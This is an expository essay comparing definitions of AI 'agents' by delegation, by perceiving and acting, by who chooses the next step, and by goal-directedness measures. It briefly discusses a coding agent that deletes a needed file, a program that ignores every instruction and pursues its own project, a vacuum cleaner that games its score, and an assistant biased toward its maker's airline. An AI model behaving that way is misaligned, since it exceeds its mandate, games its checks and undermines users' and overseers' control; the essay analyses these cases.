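The example treats failures as accidents with a known probability. A delegate can also fail its principal because it has different goals. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when delegating to such an agent is still rational. They observe that people already let advisers manage their investments, despite fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more. Their answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and which problems and options it has access to (its reach). The principal may be uncertain about all three.

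Suppose first that the principal wants to be able to delegate any decision whatever. If she and the agent share values, an earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues gives the exact condition, called total trust. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

*E*<sub>π</sub>[*X* | *E*(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

where *E*<sub>π</sub> is the principal's expectation and *E* is the agent's. In words, whenever she learns that the agent expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she must come to expect at least that amount too.

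The condition for delegating is stricter if the agent's values may differ from the person's. Under some technical assumptions, Herrmann and colleagues prove that the person must expect the agent to prefer whatever she would prefer after learning what it believes and wants. A travel assistant with a slight bias towards one airline would fail this condition, because the bias would decide some choices between flights.

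The requirement is much weaker if the principal delegates only some kinds of decision. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a principal who thinks rain is 50% likely and must accept or refuse a bet on it at a price she doesn't yet know. Her agent will say that rain is either 60% or 40% likely, but she thinks it is so underconfident that rain is certain if it says 60% and impossible if it says 40%. If the bet costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, an agent that thinks rain is 60% likely would refuse it, while she would accept it if she knew the agent's opinion. Yet at any price, she expects to do at least as well by letting the agent choose as by choosing herself before hearing its opinion.

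For less clear-cut cases, they compare how much the principal expects to lose from her own bad decisions with how much she expects to lose from the agent's. In one example, Alice can open a box or leave it shut. The box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she decides alone, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box doesn't contain, but his payoff is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers. If Bob decides, Alice gets about 1.92 on average, so his better information doesn't quite make up for his different interests.

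Reach can matter even when two people judge equally well. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but has access to two extra boxes that never lose money. Her average return is 0.67 per box, and his is 1.9. She should delegate to him even if he keeps some of the difference. Greater reach can also do harm if it gives a delegate access to worse options.

Herrmann and colleagues' scoring method needs some care, though. In a third example, a box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, and Alice would leave it shut. Bob is cautious, learns one value that isn't in the box, and charges $50. Alice should hire him according to their score, but his choices earn her only about $23 on average before the fee, so she would end up about $27 worse off than if she had done nothing. The score is the same with or without the fee, so she can't use it to decide whether the fee is worth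 paying. Their broader point still holds, since hiring him would be well worth it at $20.

The theory also assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true of real AI systems. They think that dropping this assumption would only make it harder to justify delegating everything to a system. If so, hardly any system fits the term "agent" when it is used without specifying a class of tasks.

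### The case for the definition

The argument for defining agents by delegation runs roughly as follows.

1. People need a word for systems to which they can hand over work, and a definition should suit the need it serves.
2. Handing over work differs from using a tool because the delegate has to work out some of the steps.
3. We can test how often a system gets the result, and how much supervision it needs, without deciding whether it has beliefs or intentions.
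4. A definition that mentions a principal prompts us to ask what she authorised and who answers for the outcome.
5. So when we are deciding what to hand over, or tracing who handed it over, "agent" should mean a system to which someone can openly delegate tasks.

The claim about testing is the strongest of these, although it holds only for tasks whose results someone can check. The claim that people need the word "agent" is weaker, since Critch and Krueger write perfectly well using "AI system" instead. But companies already sell programs as agents, and buyers will learn more by asking whom a program acts for, which tasks it can do, how reliably it does them and how much supervision it needs than by asking whether it is really an agent. Most of the objections concern the remaining claims, about tools and principals.

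### Calculators and thermostats

The word "agent" would be useless if it covered calculators, even though a pupil can type a long division into one and get the result she wants almost every time, with no supervision. Keeling and colleagues exclude calculators, translators and compilers because, they argue, such tools work in a predetermined way. Tomašev and colleagues exclude very simple tasks from delegation.

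Neither reply gives a sharp boundary. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, fills in thousands of details that the programmer never mentions. The owner of a thermostat sets a result, 20 degrees, and lets the device switch the heating on and off. But the thermostat follows a single built-in rule and doesn't have to find a plan or choose between plans, so it has almost none of what Falcone and Castelfranchi call discretion. The best version of the reply is that discretion comes in degrees, and that calculators and thermostats have so little that calling them agents tells us nothing.

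*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, from September 2026, offers a different reply. It separates the question of whether a system is an agent from the question of whether anyone has given it a mandate, and gets four categories:

| | Someone has given it a mandate | Nobody has |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the minimum for an agent** | Delegated agent, such as a coding agent | Autonomous agent, such as a program that learns a game by playing itself |
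| **Doesn't meet it** | Delegated system, such as a thermostat | Unmandated system, such as an interface that only guesses what help its user wants |

To meet the minimum, a system must have lasting commitments, perceive its situation, weigh how much that situation matters, choose within limits, and revise what it does based on the results. It may have some of these only in part. A thermostat's setting counts as a small mandate, because its owner chose it and can change it. But the thermostat only compares two temperatures and never weighs how much a cold room matters, so it is a delegated system. A driverless car is also delegated, rather than "autonomous" in the sense used here, if its owner picks the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives alone.

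These categories handle the thermostat case well, but they make it possible to delegate to something that isn't an agent, so delegation no longer defines agents. The minimum also depends on fine judgements. A chatbot without memory fails it because it processes each message in isolation, while one with memory and tools just passes. The paper acknowledges that a borderline score on a single feature can decide where a system belongs, and it reports no experiments showing that different people would score systems alike.

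### An agent for one person and not another

Under the exact definition, the same program can be an agent for an experienced programmer but not for a beginner who can't describe the bug. This seems odd if agency is a property of the program, like its size.

It is less odd that a system can be an agent for one person and not for another if "agent" is a word like "tutor" or "interpreter". Someone can be a good interpreter for a Spanish speaker and useless to a Finn. Defining agents by ability keeps a system's status from depending on the principal's mood, which would be a problem for the definition. If she loses patience with the system, that doesn't change what would happen if she gave it the task. Her skill does change what would happen, so she has good reason to want a measure that takes it into account. People who need to compare two programs can hold the principal constant, for example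 by giving both the same instructions.

The reply won't satisfy a biologist or philosopher who wants to know what agents have in common when nobody is using them. For that purpose, the definition's dependence on a principal is a defect.

### Wasps and programs that exceed their mandate

The exact definition requires that a person can tell an agent what she wants, so it excludes a wasp that a gardener relies on to control pests, even though the wasp does more for itself than any travel assistant. If reliance were enough, the wasp would become an agent when the gardener put away her spray. A supporter of the definition has to accept that it covers representatives but excludes many things that act for themselves.

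AI systems that exceed their mandate are a more serious problem, though an isolated lapse is easy to handle. A coding agent that oversteps once by deleting a file can still fix bugs at a high rate, so it remains an agent for that task, just as a sales representative who makes an unauthorised promise remains a representative. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* likewise counts behaviour outside the mandate as a violation by a delegated agent.

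Nobody can delegate anything to a program that ignores every instruction and carries on with a project of its own, so under the exact definition it isn't an agent for anyone. Yet this is the sort of program that people worried about AI would want to call an agent. Under the fourfold division, it becomes an autonomous agent if its principal has revoked the mandate, and responsibility for it falls on its owner, who should still be able to shut it down. Critch and Krueger can describe the danger as a loss of human control, without using the word "agent". Both solutions go beyond the definition by delegated tasks, so a regulator trying to identify dangerous systems shouldn't rely on that definition alone.

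### Is starting a program delegation?

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, objects that people activate AI systems rather than delegate to them in the ordinary sense. He imagines a fully automated car factory that runs only when a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots make a substitute out of other parts and finish a car that differs from the design. In his view, the robots haven't decided to adapt, because adapting was part of the program that the person started.

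Calderonio argues that delegation usually involves some acceptance by the delegate and a transfer of responsibility to it. A program can't accept a task, in his view, because it can't refuse to start. He grants that people also respond to outside triggers, but someone woken by an alarm clock can still stay in bed. Programming the machine to refuse at random wouldn't help, because the refusal would express the programmer's will, not the machine's.

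Falcone and Castelfranchi would deny that delegation needs acceptance, since weak delegation involves none. Calderonio allows that a person can delegate a task to a program by a one-sided act, but he denies that this makes the program an agent. So they disagree less about delegation than about what an agent has to be able to do.

The button explains why the factory is running, but not why the car has that particular substitute part, which depends on what the robots detected and which parts they had. Similarly, when a traveller asks an assistant to get her to Madrid by two, her request starts the search, but the assistant's search determines the flight. The definition by delegated tasks requires only that a person start the task and the system work out the specifics.

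Calderonio's argument about responsibility is stronger. Pressing a button doesn't pass blame to a machine, and he argues that the person who chose to press it keeps at least some control over what follows. The exact definition doesn't contradict him, because it covers only whether a system can do tasks for someone.

### The six cases

- **The thermostat** is not an agent, or is one only in a trivial sense. Its owner gives it a task but leaves it nothing to work out.
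- **AlphaGo** is an agent for anyone who wants a game of Go won. That person states the result and leaves it every move. It is an agent for no other kind of task.
- **The chatbot with no tools** is an agent for tasks whose result is a piece of text. If the traveller asks it for a letter of complaint to the airline, it has to decide what to include and how to put it. It isn't an agent for getting her to Madrid. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* would call it a delegated system if it has no memory, but someone who needs a letter has little reason to care about that.
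- **The travel assistant** is the clearest case. The traveller sets the result and a budget, and it finds the flight. If it succeeds only when she supervises every click, it is an agent at that level of supervision and not at a lower one.
- **The wasp** is not an agent, since nobody can set it a task. The definition gives the wrong answer here for anyone interested in animals, and a reasonable one for anyone hiring help.
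- **The coding agent that oversteps** is an agent for fixing bugs, provided that it fixes them often enough with the supervision available. To find out how often, we would have to decide whether a run that fixes the bug and deletes a needed file counts as a success. The programmer would surely say that it doesn't, while a test that looked only at the bug would say that it does.

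## Agents defined by perceiving and acting in an environment

Textbook definitions in computer science classify a system as an agent by how it is connected to its surroundings, whether or not anyone gave it a task. Under these definitions, a wasp can count as an agent, and so can a program that ignores everyone's instructions. The definition by delegated tasks excludes both because nobody can delegate work to them.

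### The textbook definitions

Russell and Norvig give the broadest definition. In *Intelligent Agents*, they define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through actuators. Actuators are whatever a system acts with, such as a robot's motors or a person's hands. Software can meet the definition too, since reading a file counts as sensing and writing one as acting.

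Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour with an agent function, which gives an action for every sequence of perceptions the agent might have had. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square. Someone could write the function out as a table, though for most agents the table would be enormous. The table describes only what an observer could see from outside. The agent program is the internal mechanism that produces this behaviour, and very different programs can produce the same table.

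Under this definition, an agent must perceive and act but doesn't need a goal. Russell and Norvig add a goal when they define a rational agent, which chooses the action it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and its prior knowledge. A designer usually picks the measure and can easily pick a bad one. A vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it collects can raise its score by tipping the dirt back onto the floor and collecting it again.

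Franklin and Graesser objected that every program is an agent if "environment" means whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output. Their own definition requires a system to be part of an environment and to sense it and act on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", with its actions affecting what it senses later. A spell checker that runs only when someone asks for it usually fails this definition, but one that monitors typing and corrects mistakes as they happen might meet it. In their view, whether a system is an agent also depends on its surroundings, so a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in the dark.

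Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, separated a weak notion of agency from a strong one. The weak notion has four properties:

- **Autonomy.** The system runs without people or other systems stepping in, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability.** It communicates with other agents, and perhaps with people, in some kind of language.
- **Reactivity.** It notices changes in its environment and responds in time.
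- **Pro-activeness.** It takes the initiative in pursuing a goal, and doesn't only respond to events.

Reactivity and pro-activeness are in tension. In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge points out that it is easy to build a system with either property but hard to balance the two. A travel assistant that reacted too little would keep arranging the airport taxi after the airline had cancelled the flight. One that reacted too much would restart its search whenever a fare changed and never book anything.

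The strong notion adds ideas that we normally apply to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Engineers have taken these ideas literally. Wooldridge describes a family of programs that choose their actions by manipulating stored records of their beliefs, desires and intentions, though a record labelled "belief" may not be a belief in the philosopher's sense.

### Agents in reinforcement learning

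In reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error, "agent" has a more technical meaning. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner and decision-maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. Calling a program an agent in this sense doesn't imply that it has a mind. Sutton and Barto say they use "agent", "environment" and "action" where engineers would write "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal" because more people understand the everyday words.

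The agent and the environment interact in a loop:

1. At time *t*, the agent receives an observation, which is some representation of the environment's state, *S*<sub>t</sub>.
2. It chooses an action, *A*<sub>t</sub>.
3. One step later, it receives a number called the reward, *R*<sub>t+1</sub>, and finds itself in a new state, *S*<sub>t+1</sub>.
4. The cycle repeats, until the task ends if it has an end.

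The agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of the return, *G*<sub>t</sub>, which in the simplest case is the sum of all the rewards still to come, up to a final step *T*:

*G*<sub>t</sub> = *R*<sub>t+1</sub> + *R*<sub>t+2</sub> + … + *R*<sub>T</sub>

Suppose a Go program receives +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every move before the end. A move that wins 60% of the time and loses otherwise has an expected return of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A move that wins 55% of the time has an expected return of 0.1, so the program should prefer the 60% move even if the other captures more stones. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding captures, because a program may then learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

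Their approach rests on the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be treated as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. They don't insist that it suits every problem.

Sutton and Barto also treat whatever the agent can't change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. They place the reward there too, even if a chip inside the robot computes it, because the reward defines the task. By this rule, the scaffold around a language model would normally be part of the environment, and the model alone would be the agent. But they allow different boundaries for different purposes, so someone asking what deleted a file can still count the model and scaffold as one system.

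A program needs no skill to fill this role. Researchers call it the agent from the first step of training, when its moves may be close to random.

### Whose goals?

The definitions differ over where an agent's goals come from. Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" suggests that an agent must want something for itself. Wooldridge defines an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in its environment "in order to meet its design objectives", which come from whoever built it.

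Franklin and Graesser let an agent's "own agenda" consist of drives that evolved or goals that another agent designed into it. "Own" then means little more than that the system carries the goal and acts on it without anyone operating the system, so the two definitions nearly agree.

Taken literally, "own" gives strange results for the travel assistant. If it does exactly what the traveller wants, it has no agenda except hers and so isn't an agent, but it would become one if it started pursuing its own aim at her expense. This reading might suit someone who studies how people lose control of AI systems, but it would exclude the programs that work as their buyers hope.

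"Design objectives" causes a different problem, because the traveller didn't design the assistant. Suppose its maker earns commission from one airline and built the assistant to favour that airline. When the assistant books her an expensive seat with them, it meets its design objectives but serves her badly. Wooldridge's definition makes it an agent in either case, and leaves open whether her objectives or the maker's should count.

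Wooldridge also expects an agent to decide for itself whether to do what another agent requests. He contrasts agents with objects, the components of many ordinary programs, which don't control when other components trigger them, and he quotes the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." He was thinking of programs that belong to different organisations and share no goal. For example, an airline's booking agent shouldn't give away a seat just because a traveller's assistant asks for it. But the traveller would usually prefer her own assistant to obey her more as an object would.

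### Why the thermostat counts

Wooldridge accepts that any control system can be viewed as an agent, including a thermostat, since it perceives and acts. He notes that even an agent this simple can fail if someone has left the door open.

Textbook authors accept this because they use the word "agent" to analyse systems, not to give some of them a special status. Russell and Norvig even apply it to a pocket calculator, which "chooses" to display 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =". They think this description is allowed but would hardly help anyone understand a calculator. In their view, all engineering produces things that interact with the world, and AI deals with those that have substantial computing resources and difficult decisions to make.

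A broad definition can also serve as a base for narrower ones. Franklin and Graesser compare their method to that of mathematicians, who define a very general kind of space and then add conditions to pick out the spaces they want to study. Wooldridge similarly reserves "intelligent agent" for a system that is reactive, pro-active and social, so a thermostat is an agent but not an intelligent one.

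The drawback is that calling a system an "agent" conveys very little. Brinnae Bent's *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* proposes stricter minimum requirements. An agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep track of the environment's state between interactions. A thermostat doesn't plan, so it wouldn't qualify. Bent also requires goals that adapt to the environment instead of fixed targets. That seems too strict, because AlphaGo plans better than almost anything else even though its target never changes.

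### Who chooses the next step

Engineers who build systems around language models need a narrower definition than Russell and Norvig's. Nearly everything they make takes input and produces output, and so would count as an agent under theirs.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* divides "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. In a workflow, prewritten code determines the order in which the system calls models and tools. In an agent, the model directs the process and chooses the tools.

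LangChain, a company that makes software for building such systems, draws the boundary slightly differently. Its article *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application". Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its steps. LangChain had used almost the same wording in *What is an agent?* (2024), whose author admitted that it wasn't perfect.

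The two companies disagree about whether a router is an agent. Suppose a model reads each message to an airline and sends it down one of three fixed paths, for refunds, technical problems or general questions. Anthropic lists this as a workflow because a programmer laid out every path. Ou counts a system as an agent once the model chooses the next step, which puts the router at the low end of a spectrum of agents.

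A system that follows a script for most requests is a harder case. Suppose an airline's rebooking program handles 90 of every 100 requests in four fixed steps: it looks up the booking, applies the fare rules, finds the next flight and sends an offer. It passes the other ten to a language model, which chooses its own tools and takes 36 steps on average. The script and the model then take 360 steps each, so the model handles a tenth of the requests but takes half of the steps. It perhaps also makes nearly every decision that could go badly wrong.

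This program is a workflow with an agent inside it. Anthropic's distinction works well for those parts, but it classifies the whole only as an "agentic system". Ou expects most real systems to be blends like this and would ask how much of the control flow the model determines. That could be a tenth or a half, depending on whether we count requests or steps.

Now suppose the model decides how to handle every request and chooses the same four steps nine times in ten. Both companies would call this an agent even on the routine requests, because the model could have chosen other steps. A passenger might not be able to tell it from the scripted version. If the two systems behaved identically in every possible situation, they would have the same agent function in Russell and Norvig's sense, and only their programs would differ.

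The engineers' test is useful because it concerns the program. When a model chooses the steps instead of a script, the team no longer knows which steps the program will follow and has to test for unexpected ones. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for tasks whose steps nobody can predict. The test is too narrow as a general definition, because LangChain's version, read literally, excludes all wasps and any robot that doesn't use a language model.

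### Definitions from standards bodies

*Information technology* (2022), the AI vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines an AI agent as any automated entity that senses its surroundings, responds to them and acts to achieve "its goals". This is close to Russell and Norvig's definition with a goal added. The vocabulary also defines an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", so it includes both sides of the dispute about whose goals count.

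The definition is older than today's coding agents, but a December 2025 correction of the text left it unchanged, and Slovenia's July 2026 edition repeats it. ISO/IEC's draft *Amendment 1* (2025) adds terms for generative AI. In June, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, was also drafting *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks* (2026).

Singapore's government published a framework for governing agentic AI in January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes it as stating that "There is no consensus on what defines an agent". The framework instead lists common features: some independent planning and action, over several steps, towards a goal that the user defines. Because it mentions a user, this description is closer to the definition by delegated tasks than to the textbook definitions.

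### What these definitions leave out

The textbook definitions let people describe a system without first deciding whom it works for or whether it has a mind. A biologist can apply them to an insect, and a safety researcher can apply them to a program that has escaped everyone's control. The definition by delegated tasks does not cover such a program.

These definitions are much less informative about what a system can do or how dangerous it is. Wooldridge mentions nuclear reactor controllers as more complex control systems than thermostats, and both are agents under his definition. Comparing systems by ability or risk requires further criteria. Separating workflows from agents isn't enough, because a fixed script that pays invoices can lose more money than an agent that can only read files.

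Russell and Norvig provide some of the missing information, though not in the definition. They ask designers to begin by writing down the performance measure, the environment, the actuators and the sensors. For the coding agent, these might be the number of tests passed, the project's folders, a set of commands that includes "delete", and the contents of files. Anyone who reads that list can see that the agent can destroy something and why it might, since a score based only on passing tests doesn't drop when the agent deletes a file the tests don't use.

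### Verdicts on the six cases

| Case | Perceives and acts | Pursues its own agenda over time | Weak notion | Model chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes, during a game | Doubtful | No |
| Chatbot with no tools | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Travel assistant | Yes | Yes, if a goal set by others counts | Yes | Yes, unless it follows a script |
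| Wasp | Yes | Yes | Not covered | No |
| Coding agent that oversteps | Yes | Yes, if a goal set by others counts | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat fails the weak notion of agency because it has no language and takes no initiative. AlphaGo is the clearest example of a reinforcement-learning agent, but its only social behavior is playing its moves. It fails the engineers' test only because it has no language model. The test requires one because of what engineers were building when they wrote it.

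The chatbot is the hardest case to classify. It receives text and produces text, which is enough to meet Russell and Norvig's definition. But Franklin and Graesser describe agents as needing nobody else to feed them input or to interpret and use their output, and a chatbot needs a person for both. Wooldridge has a similar reason for distinguishing agents from MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on blood infections. MYCIN learned about the patient only through a user and could only give advice. On balance, a chatbot with no tools is an agent only in the broadest sense.

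The travel assistant easily qualifies as an agent as long as "its own agenda" can include a goal that someone else gave it. The wasp is an agent for Russell and Norvig and for Franklin and Graesser, but Wooldridge and Jennings were defining computer systems. Russell and Norvig discuss the sphex, a wasp that drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes inside to check before bringing it in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches meanwhile, the wasp drags it back and starts the routine again, and it may do so dozens of times. They conclude that the wasp lacks autonomy, meaning that it relies on built-in knowledge and doesn't learn from what it perceives. The wasp is still highly autonomous in the more common sense of acting without direction.

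The coding agent is an agent under every definition in the table, and it remains one when it deletes the file, because a deletion is an action on the environment. Russell and Norvig could call the deletion irrational if the agent's performance measure covered damage to other programs, since a rational agent looks before it crosses the road, and this one could have checked whether anything else used the file. But they could not say that the agent exceeded its mandate, because their definition includes no principal who could have given it one.

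## Agents identified by how well goals predict their behaviour

The textbook definitions count the coding agent as an agent, but they don't help predict what it will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead considered a system an agent to the extent that we predict its behaviour better by assuming it has beliefs and goals than by describing its mechanism. Nobody needs to have given it those goals.

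### The intentional stance

Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. We treat a system as if it were rational, work out what beliefs and goals it should have, and expect it to do whatever would best achieve those goals. He contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics and what we know of its construction. In the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what its makers built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock.

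*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but a "want" to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. The third example is a game-playing computer, in this case AlphaGo. A mechanical description of its neural network would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. The network plays well even when it reacts to the board without searching ahead, so the intentional stance can apply to a system that doesn't plan.

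Taking the intentional stance is also optional. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of regarding a system "as if" it were an agent, holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many different ways.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer watches what a system does and considers two hypotheses. If it is a device, some rule leads directly from its inputs to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually picks the best action for reaching it. The observer starts by thinking the two equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule:

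P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

*M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals it might have. *M*<sub>d</sub> is the probability of the same actions if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules it might follow.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices reacted only to the cell in front and to their own last move. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. In the results below, each number is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

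| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

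For the straight route, the gap of about 6.85 gives odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of the system being an agent. The 66-step route shows that a system can be quite bad at reaching its goal and still count as an agent.

The result for the triangle that changed balloons depends on the observer's assumptions. The agent score is 30.3 if the observer allows for a change of goal. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps one goal throughout, the score rises to 92.1 and the triangle counts as a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this sort of dependence and call the probability subjective.

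Very general descriptions raise a more technical difficulty. If a device can be any computer program, it can include a planner that works out the best action for some goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that planner to the description, however long anyone watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for running time, which increases the penalty for including a planner.

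### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that a method which considers only what a system actually does can mistake an accident for an agent. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly. The paper also points out that a system with only two possible actions has very little behaviour to summarise, so a goal can't make the summary much shorter.

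Their own definition of an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices, whereas the rock won't grow if someone widens the pipe.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%.

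Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, and gives it enough practice to learn this. Choosing right then gets it the cheese only 30% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to choosing left, so if it keeps choosing right, it wasn't doing so to get the cheese.

A further experiment can separate ends from means. The experimenter makes the cheese appear regardless of where the mouse is standing. If the mouse then stops caring how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

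Kenton and colleagues developed an algorithm that uses experiments like these to work out which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals. They proved it correct under five assumptions, one of which is that agents always respond optimally. Another rules out cases where a person and a robot have exactly the same goal. If applied to such a pair anyway, the algorithm counts them as a single agent, which the researchers regard as a flaw to fix. This is a problem for anyone interested in delegation, because the algorithm could not distinguish a perfectly faithful assistant from its principal.

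Under this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished program generally isn't, because it no longer learns. They consider this an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

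### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure that comes in degrees. They also objected that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm needs someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms" without a definition of the term. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent only if the diagram includes those labels.

Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the answer to a question about prediction. How much better can we predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random? For a policy π and a utility function *U*, which gives a number to each outcome according to how good it is,

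MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> *E*<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log π′(*D* | *observations*) − log(1/*n*<sub>*D*</sub>) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions *D*, and *n*<sub>*D*</sub> is the number of options in each. The policies π′ are models of what a system pursuing *U* might do, one for each level of success from worst to best. Each policy is as random as it can be while still achieving its level. Because the policies cover every level, a system doesn't have to be highly competent to count as having goals.

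Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

1. The model that predicts this mouse best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.
2. The average log probability that this model gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50.
3. Random guessing gives each option a probability of one half, and log 0.5 is −0.69.
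4. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. One that goes to the cheese 60% of the time scores only 0.02, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make its score negative.

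MEG tests whether a goal predicts behaviour better than random guessing, whereas Dennett asked whether it predicts better than a mechanical description. This difference matters for simple machines. A thermostat that always heats when the room is too cold, and never otherwise, gets the top MEG score of 0.69 for each decision, even though its wiring predicts its behaviour just as well. So a high MEG score is evidence that a system's behaviour is organised around a goal, but not that we need the goal to understand it.

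Scores also depend on how hard the goal is to reach, because achieving an easy goal is weak evidence of trying to achieve it. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues measured policies that were optimal for reaching a target area. As the target grew from one square to three, the score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, then rose to 18.9 for four squares. When the algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the scores stayed between about 32 and 36. The policies always went to the nearest target squares, so they behaved as if the goal were to reach those squares in particular.

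A score can be meaningless if it measures goal-directedness towards the wrong thing. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations where it was measured. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different early move leads them into different situations.

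### Trying, failing and thinking

All these methods judge a system from outside. Some alignment researchers argue that this isn't enough, because a system with limited knowledge or computing power can try to do something and fail. They say we need to know how the system thinks to find out what it is trying to do.

The formal methods allow for some failure, as the 66-step route to the balloon showed. But they treat mistakes mainly as random noise, and real mistakes are often systematic. A mouse that loves cheese might have a defective sense of smell that makes it believe the cheese is on the left when it is on the right, and vice versa, so that it always goes the wrong way. MEG would give this mouse the top score, and the natural reading would be that it hates cheese. An observer who allows for false beliefs can explain the behaviour by either a dislike of cheese or a false belief about where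 it is, and more observations of the same kind won't show which is right.

The intentional stance also works best when we already have a good idea of a system's goals. We can predict a cat's behaviour because we know a lot about cats, but we were hoping to use the stance to discover the goals of a large neural network.

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) object that predicting behaviour from supposed beliefs and desires isn't the same as finding the mechanism that causes it. They distinguish systems that pursue goals from those that switch between goals, those that generate goals and those that themselves determine what they do. Philosophers discussing moral responsibility usually have self-determining systems in mind, while most work on the intentional stance starts from systems that pursue goals.

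A definition based on cognition might count a system as goal-directed if it searches through possible plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside it. This would exclude an ant that helps to build a complex nest by following simple instincts. The definition is hard to apply because nobody knows what would count as an explicit representation of an objective in a human brain. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that looking inside a network could show which outcomes it pursues, and might give answers that hold up better in new situations, but they thought the techniques for doing so were still at an early stage.

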